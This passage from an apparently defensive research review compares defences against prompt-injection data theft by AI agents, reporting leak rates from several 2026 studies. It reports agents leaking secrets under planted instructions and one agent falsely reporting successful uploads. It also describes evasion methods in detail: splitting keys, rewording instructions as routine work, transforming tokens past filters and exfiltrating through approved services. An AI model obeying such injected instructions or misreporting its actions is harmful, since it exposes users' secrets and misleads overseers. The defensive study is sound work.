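The attackers would need to know the policy, hold accounts with the permitted services and see which attempts failed so they could adapt. Any allowlist would look perfect against a fixed set of attacks that all use a server that isn't on the list. The GitHub cases show that testers would also have to look beyond their own server and search for the canaries in comments, logs, proposed changes and anywhere else on a permitted service that an outsider can read.

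If the agent refuses the hostile instruction, the test never reaches the network controls. Rehberger noticed that Claude Code and Amazon Q both declined to contact well-known security-testing services, so a canary server hosted on one of them could make a weak network policy look strong. Testers can avoid this by running a script that always attempts the leak, to test the network controls alone, then repeating the test with a real agent to measure the controls and the model's judgement together.

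The results should also include the share of legitimate tasks that each policy broke, because a policy can stop leaks simply by blocking the agent's work. If adaptive attackers rarely got a canary past the short, account-bound list, and most tasks still finished, the defenders would have good reason to treat an approved host as safe. If the attackers did about as well against that list as against the vendor's default, the critics would be right that the choice of hosts matters less than what the agent can read.

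## Which defences stopped leaks in controlled tests?

Several research groups have tested different defences against the same attack and counted the leaks. Their results bear on a disagreement about how far defences can rely on recognising hostile instructions or secrets. A hardened prompt works only if the model recognises a hostile instruction, and a content filter works only if it recognises the secret. Limits on destinations or access, such as an allowlist, capability isolation or a sandbox without keys, don't depend on recognising either.

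Critics of recognition argue that an attacker can keep changing the wording of an instruction, or the form of a secret, until something gets through. Supporters argue that the best models now ignore nearly every injection, while limits stop useful work and still leave some services open.

### A leak behind a harmless reply

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that automatically fetches a preview of any web page its user mentions. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, with a tool for making web requests. The testers put a made-up key in the model's context and planted a hostile instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The user asked only for a summary, and the testers ran a server that recorded what arrived.

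Requests reached that server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked harmless, so a safety check that read only the reply would have missed those leaks. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the injections almost certainly caused the requests.

To compare defences, Lan and colleagues took a version of the attack that always worked and ran it 30 times against each one.

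| Defence | Agent tried to send | Request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rules and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |

The prompt rules helped somewhat, but the delimiters alone did nothing. With delimiters added to the rules, leaks occurred in 17 runs instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

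The allowlist gives the clearest result, because the agent tried to send the key in every run and the software blocked it every time. But the testers deliberately chose a domain that was plainly outside the list, so the result shows only that the rule worked as written. They did not test approved services that accept a stranger's data, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could go through a legitimate site instead.

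The server recorded no leaks with either of the two content filters, but this is weak evidence that the filters catch secrets. A filter that checks finished requests should not change how often the model tries to send one, yet attempts fell to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes altered the key, or avoided random-looking text while the filter was on. However, nothing in their description indicates that the model knew about the filters, and the server should have recorded any key altered enough to pass the keyword filter. Something else may have differed between the conditions, or the software may have logged attempts differently.

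Security rules in a prompt were also unreliable in other experiments. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, reports that rules in the system prompt lowered the leak rate only from 94.22% to 93.49%. An explicit prohibition in the user's own request worked much better, but the leak rate was still 50.12%.

Even an allowlist is unreliable if it exists only in the prompt. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) gave a ticket-selling assistant a written list of permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others. Llama 3.3 still followed an instruction hidden in a customer review and fetched a forbidden internal address in all ten trials, up from six without the list. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never fetched the address, with or without the list. The software would have fetched any address the model requested, so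 protection depended entirely on the model's judgement.

### One secret in several requests

Half of the 480 runs in *Silent Egress* asked the agent to split the key into four pieces and send them separately. To measure the effect on a filter that sees one request at a time, Lan and colleagues use a figure called Leak@k:

Leak@k = runs with sensitive data in at least one of the first k requests ÷ all runs

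Leak@1 covers only the first request, and Leak@3 the first three. Splitting the key reduced Leak@1 from 0.967 to 0.263. It also reduced the share of runs in which anything reached the server from about 99% to 77%, probably because the agent had to follow longer instructions and keep track of the pieces.

The reported Leak@3 for split keys is 0.158, lower than the Leak@1 of 0.263. That is impossible under this definition, because a run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. The Leak@1 figure also seems low, since the definition counts any fragment of the key and 77% of the split runs sent something. The scoring may have recognised only longer fragments, but that would not explain why Leak@3 is lower than Leak@1.

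The fall in reliability therefore seems sounder than the exact fall in Leak@1. Lan and colleagues also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but they don't report it, so we don't know how many whole keys got out. They recommend that monitors compare requests with each other. An allowlist blocks each piece separately, so it doesn't need this comparison.

### The same attack in different words

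*The Framing Gap* tests recognition more directly by keeping the aim of the attack fixed and changing its wording. An agent had to summarise a web page while holding a fake access token, which its rules allowed it to send to only one trusted host. In each trial it made one decision, either to send data or to finish. The testers paired every hostile page with a clean one and counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the token on the hostile page but not on the clean one.

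gpt-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the testers reworded the request to look like a routine part of the job, it leaked in 64 of 160 trials (40%), including 20 trials of a plain version that never worked. When they repeated the reworded attacks, it leaked in 31.9% of trials. Five of the six models tested leaked far more often with the reworded attacks than with the plain ones.

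Five wordings of one attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have succeeded about 96% of the time. The 40% rate therefore depends heavily on which wordings the testers wrote, and a 0% success rate on a fixed list of attacks may mean only that the list left out the ones that work.

Better rules in the prompt could stop the leaks, but not dependably. A broad clause forbidding disclosure in any form reduced leaks to 0 in 120 trials. When the testers removed that clause and kept a list of specific prohibitions, 48.8% of trials leaked. A company could easily write only the specific prohibitions and believe they gave the same protection.

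The testers then compared defences on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Defence | Reworded attacks that leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for the web page | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a version of the model fine-tuned to resist injections | 32.5% |
| Capability isolation (planner and reader) | 0% |
| Destination allowlist | 0% |

SecAlign's rate is higher than the undefended one, but the difference could be chance, so it is not good evidence that SecAlign made the agent worse. SecAlign stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the undefended model always obeyed it. The training worked on the kind of attack it was meant for but did not carry over to an agent guarding a token.

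The zero leak counts for the allowlist and capability isolation follow from the design. The test counted a leak when the token went to any host except the trusted one, which was the only host the allowlist permitted. With capability isolation, the component that read the page never held the token. The experiment confirms that these two defences work as designed, unlike the others tested.

With capability isolation, the agent also summarised nine of ten clean pages adequately. This is a small sample, and summarising suits the method unusually well because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains.

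Content inspection did poorly once the attacker adapted to it. In a separate test on gpt-4o, some pages contained instructions to change the form of the token before sending it. With a filter that searched for the exact token, 50.0% of these trials leaked, compared with 56.7% without a filter. An improved filter stopped every form its designers had anticipated, but 33.3% of the trials leaked when the testers used other forms.

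### Evidence that recognition can work

In *The Framing Gap*, recognition worked much better when a separate model did it. A small model that only had to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret flagged all 80 reworded pages it saw, with no false alarms on clean ones. This is a best case, because the testers specified what kinds of behaviour to look for and did not try to evade detection. The result still suggests that a model is poor at judging text while using it for another task, and that a second model can judge that text well.

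In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise disguised secrets from a model's internal state while the model was hiding data in its output. The classifier then recognised a type of disguise that was missing from its training, scoring between 0.975 and 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The method needs access to the model's internal state, which a filter on outgoing text doesn't have. A company using a commercial model through an API normally doesn't have it either.

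The ChatGPT product also resisted the reworded attacks from *The Framing Gap*, leaking the token in 0 of 48 trials. That result is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 7%. The trials checked only whether the token appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and ChatGPT had no connector for sending data. The testers could not determine whether the model, its instructions or a filter prevented the leaks.

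### When an approved destination receives the secret

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested the case that Lan and colleagues had left out. Their agent ran on a local open model and did small jobs in a code project, some of which required uploading a report to an approved service. In several attacks, a planted instruction told the agent to send a secret to that same service. The larger of their two main experiments had 300 runs.

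| Defence | Attack runs with harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules on each tool call, including its destination | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without a network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with approved uploads sent from outside the sandbox | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for lines from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Harm here includes changes to protected files, but every case in the last two rows was a leak through the approved service. The sandbox without a network stopped all the harm, but it also stopped every job that needed an upload. Restoring those uploads brought the leaks back, because the rule checked each request's destination but not its contents. The content search stopped half of these leaks. The two it missed came from two runs of the same task, in which the agent sent a secret in a slightly different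 form.

They then tried a stricter rule that let through only one fixed public message. This is an allowlist for contents, so it doesn't need a description of the secret. The first version blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both honest uploads because the agent had formatted a line break differently. A version that tolerated such differences blocked both attacks and delivered both honest uploads. Four runs are very few, and the method suits only messages that someone can specify in advance, perhaps a status report but not a code change or a reply to a customer.

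Tracking where data came from could work for a wider range of messages. Lan and colleagues and *The Framing Gap* both recommend it, but neither tested it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a version called FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and has software outside the agent's model check every attempt to write or share them. FlowSeal cut leaks from 52.2% to 0.5% against one form of persuasion. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with it, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

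The attacker in those tests was another person talking to the agent, and the paper explicitly excludes injections. FlowSeal also uses a language model to classify whether a text reveals a protected record, although that model never receives the attacker's conversation with the agent. The result makes tracking look promising for mail and documents, where destinations have to stay open, but tracking still needs to be tested against injections.

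### Defences around a real command shell

The agent in *The Framing Gap* could only send data or stop. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with a working command shell, as a coding agent would have. They used 126 attack scenarios, some aimed at stealing data and others at running the attacker's commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked even once.

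Their own defence, Argus, watches what the agent's programs ask of the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection, and blocks actions that don't fit the user's request. They compared it with others on GPT-5.1:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| Delimiters | 97.3% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in tool results | 96.4% | 100% |
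| DataSentinel, a classifier for incoming text | 77.8% | 100% |
| CaMeL, a full form of capability isolation | 45.2% | 77.0% |
| Argus | 38.9% | 98.2% |

The prompt defences were almost useless here too. CaMeL's 45.2% was far higher than the zero that a simpler form of isolation achieved in *The Framing Gap*. One reason is that some attacks came in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. Isolation may also work poorly with a shell, because that one permitted tool can do almost anything.

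Running Argus outside the model protects it from tampering by the agent, but Argus still has to judge what the user meant, partly by using a second language model. It did well against attacks that started unusual programs but badly against theft that looked like normal work. In the scenarios that used web pages, files and search results, between 53% and 80% of the attacks still succeeded on three of the four models tested.

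*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) examined Progent, a defence that relies more on fixed rules and checks the name and details of each tool call against a policy. On a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to exploit the part of Progent that updates its policy did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

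Narisetty and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which adaptive attackers broke twelve published recognition-based defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They are cautious about the comparison because their own tailored attack may have been weak. Disguising the request seems to have made the agent less likely to follow it. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer tasks (27.1%, down from 45.2%) and made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

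### Which results carry over to current models

Both *Silent Egress* and *The Framing Gap* used models that were small or old by late 2026, and the choice of model can greatly affect the results. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to write compliance reports. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. Instructions to leak data succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Sonnet 5.

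The leak rates without defences and with only a hardened prompt are therefore probably much higher than they would be for today's best models. The allowlist results should be more reliable for these models, because a proxy blocks a forbidden connection whichever model attempts it.

But many agents don't run on the best models. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected real injections from GitHub and replayed them to five recent models. The injections failed on four, including Claude Opus 5.5, but succeeded about one time in five on GPT-5.6 Luna, the kind of small, fast model a project would choose to read every new bug report. Each model gave only one response and the tools were mock-ups, so the study doesn't cover what an agent might do several steps later.

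The strongest current models also resist some attacks much better than others. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi et al., 2026) tested 12 models on long office tasks in finance, law and consulting. GPT-6 Astra followed none of the instructions planted in files and messages. It read the planted text in 77% to 80% of runs when the text was there from the start, but in only 17% to 27% when a program added it during the task, so the result is weaker evidence that it resists instructions added mid-task. When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to run a script that an attacker had supplied or replaced, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs. Script attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in only 3% to 27% of runs, but it followed a few of the planted instructions.

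Models also leaked secrets more readily inside the organisation than outside it. They often refused to email a secret to a stranger but put it in a shared folder or calendar that an unauthorised colleague could read. An allowlist would do little to stop this, because the folder is on a service the company has approved. Yang and colleagues ran each case once and tested no added defences.

Attackers improve along with the models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks better than the other Gemini models tested, but the strongest automated attacker still sometimes succeeded against it.

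The artificial secrets and tasks also limit the results. A random token never appears in harmless text, so a filter that searches for it raises no false alarms, whereas a filter looking for confidential source code would raise many. Lan and colleagues made leaks easier by putting the key directly into the model's context, so the attacker didn't have to get the agent to find it. *The Framing Gap* made leaks harder by testing only a single decision, because a real agent can try again after a refusal, as Devin did when its first requests failed.

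### What the limits cost

The best argument against relying on limits is that they also prevent useful work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) measured this for 12 recent models on 89 programming tasks. The strictest policy, which combined a network allowlist with mostly read-only files and no administrator rights, lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and made seven of the tasks impossible.

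The allowlist may account for only a small part of that loss. An intermediate policy removed administrator rights but left files and the network open. Under this policy, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding the file and network limits lowered it only to 53.9%. Grok 4.5, running in its maker's own agent software, fell from 82.0% to 73.0% under the intermediate policy, then rose to 74.9% with the added limits. Those limits did make Grok's work about 50% more expensive, because it spent longer looking for ways to finish. Two models are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a reasonable allowlist hinders a coding agent less than its reputation implies.

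Capability isolation seems to reduce task completion more. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack rates of the defences tested, 2.5% with Llama 3.3 and 5% with GPT-4o mini. With CaMeL, the agents completed only 25% and 32.5% of their tasks, compared with 35% and 70% without a defence. The tasks were office work such as handling email, where the next step often depends on what a message contains. For that kind of work, the 90% in *The Framing Gap* is much too high.

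### A test that would decide the question

None of these experiments compares defences that try to recognise attacks with defences that limit what the agent can access, using a leading model of late 2026 and attackers who adapt to each defence. Such a test would give one current agent the same long tasks under three setups. The first would depend only on recognising attacks, using a well-trained model, a separate classifier for incoming text and a filter on outgoing requests. The second would use only access limits, with a short allowlist, no usable keys and only the files the task needs. The third would combine both.

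The data at risk should include source code and private letters as well as planted tokens, because ordinary text is the hardest to recognise. Testers should also check everything that arrived rather than rely on the agent's account or a single detector. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the agent reported a successful upload after every refusal. In another, their leak detector missed three disclosures that they later found in the saved requests.

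The test also has to be much larger than existing ones. Ruling out a leak rate above 1% takes about 300 independent trials without a leak. These trials should cover many different tasks, because repeating one task mostly measures the leak rate for that task.

Companies could reasonably rely on recognition alone for most data if it kept leaks below 1% even after each attacker had made a hundred attempts, and if the agent finished clearly more work than it did under the limits. If the leak rate with recognition rose with each new attempt while the rate under the limits stayed flat, recognition would be useful only as an addition to the limits. If attackers regularly got code or letters out through the approved services, a short allowlist would not be enough for that data, and the agent would need either less access to it or a working way to track where it goes.
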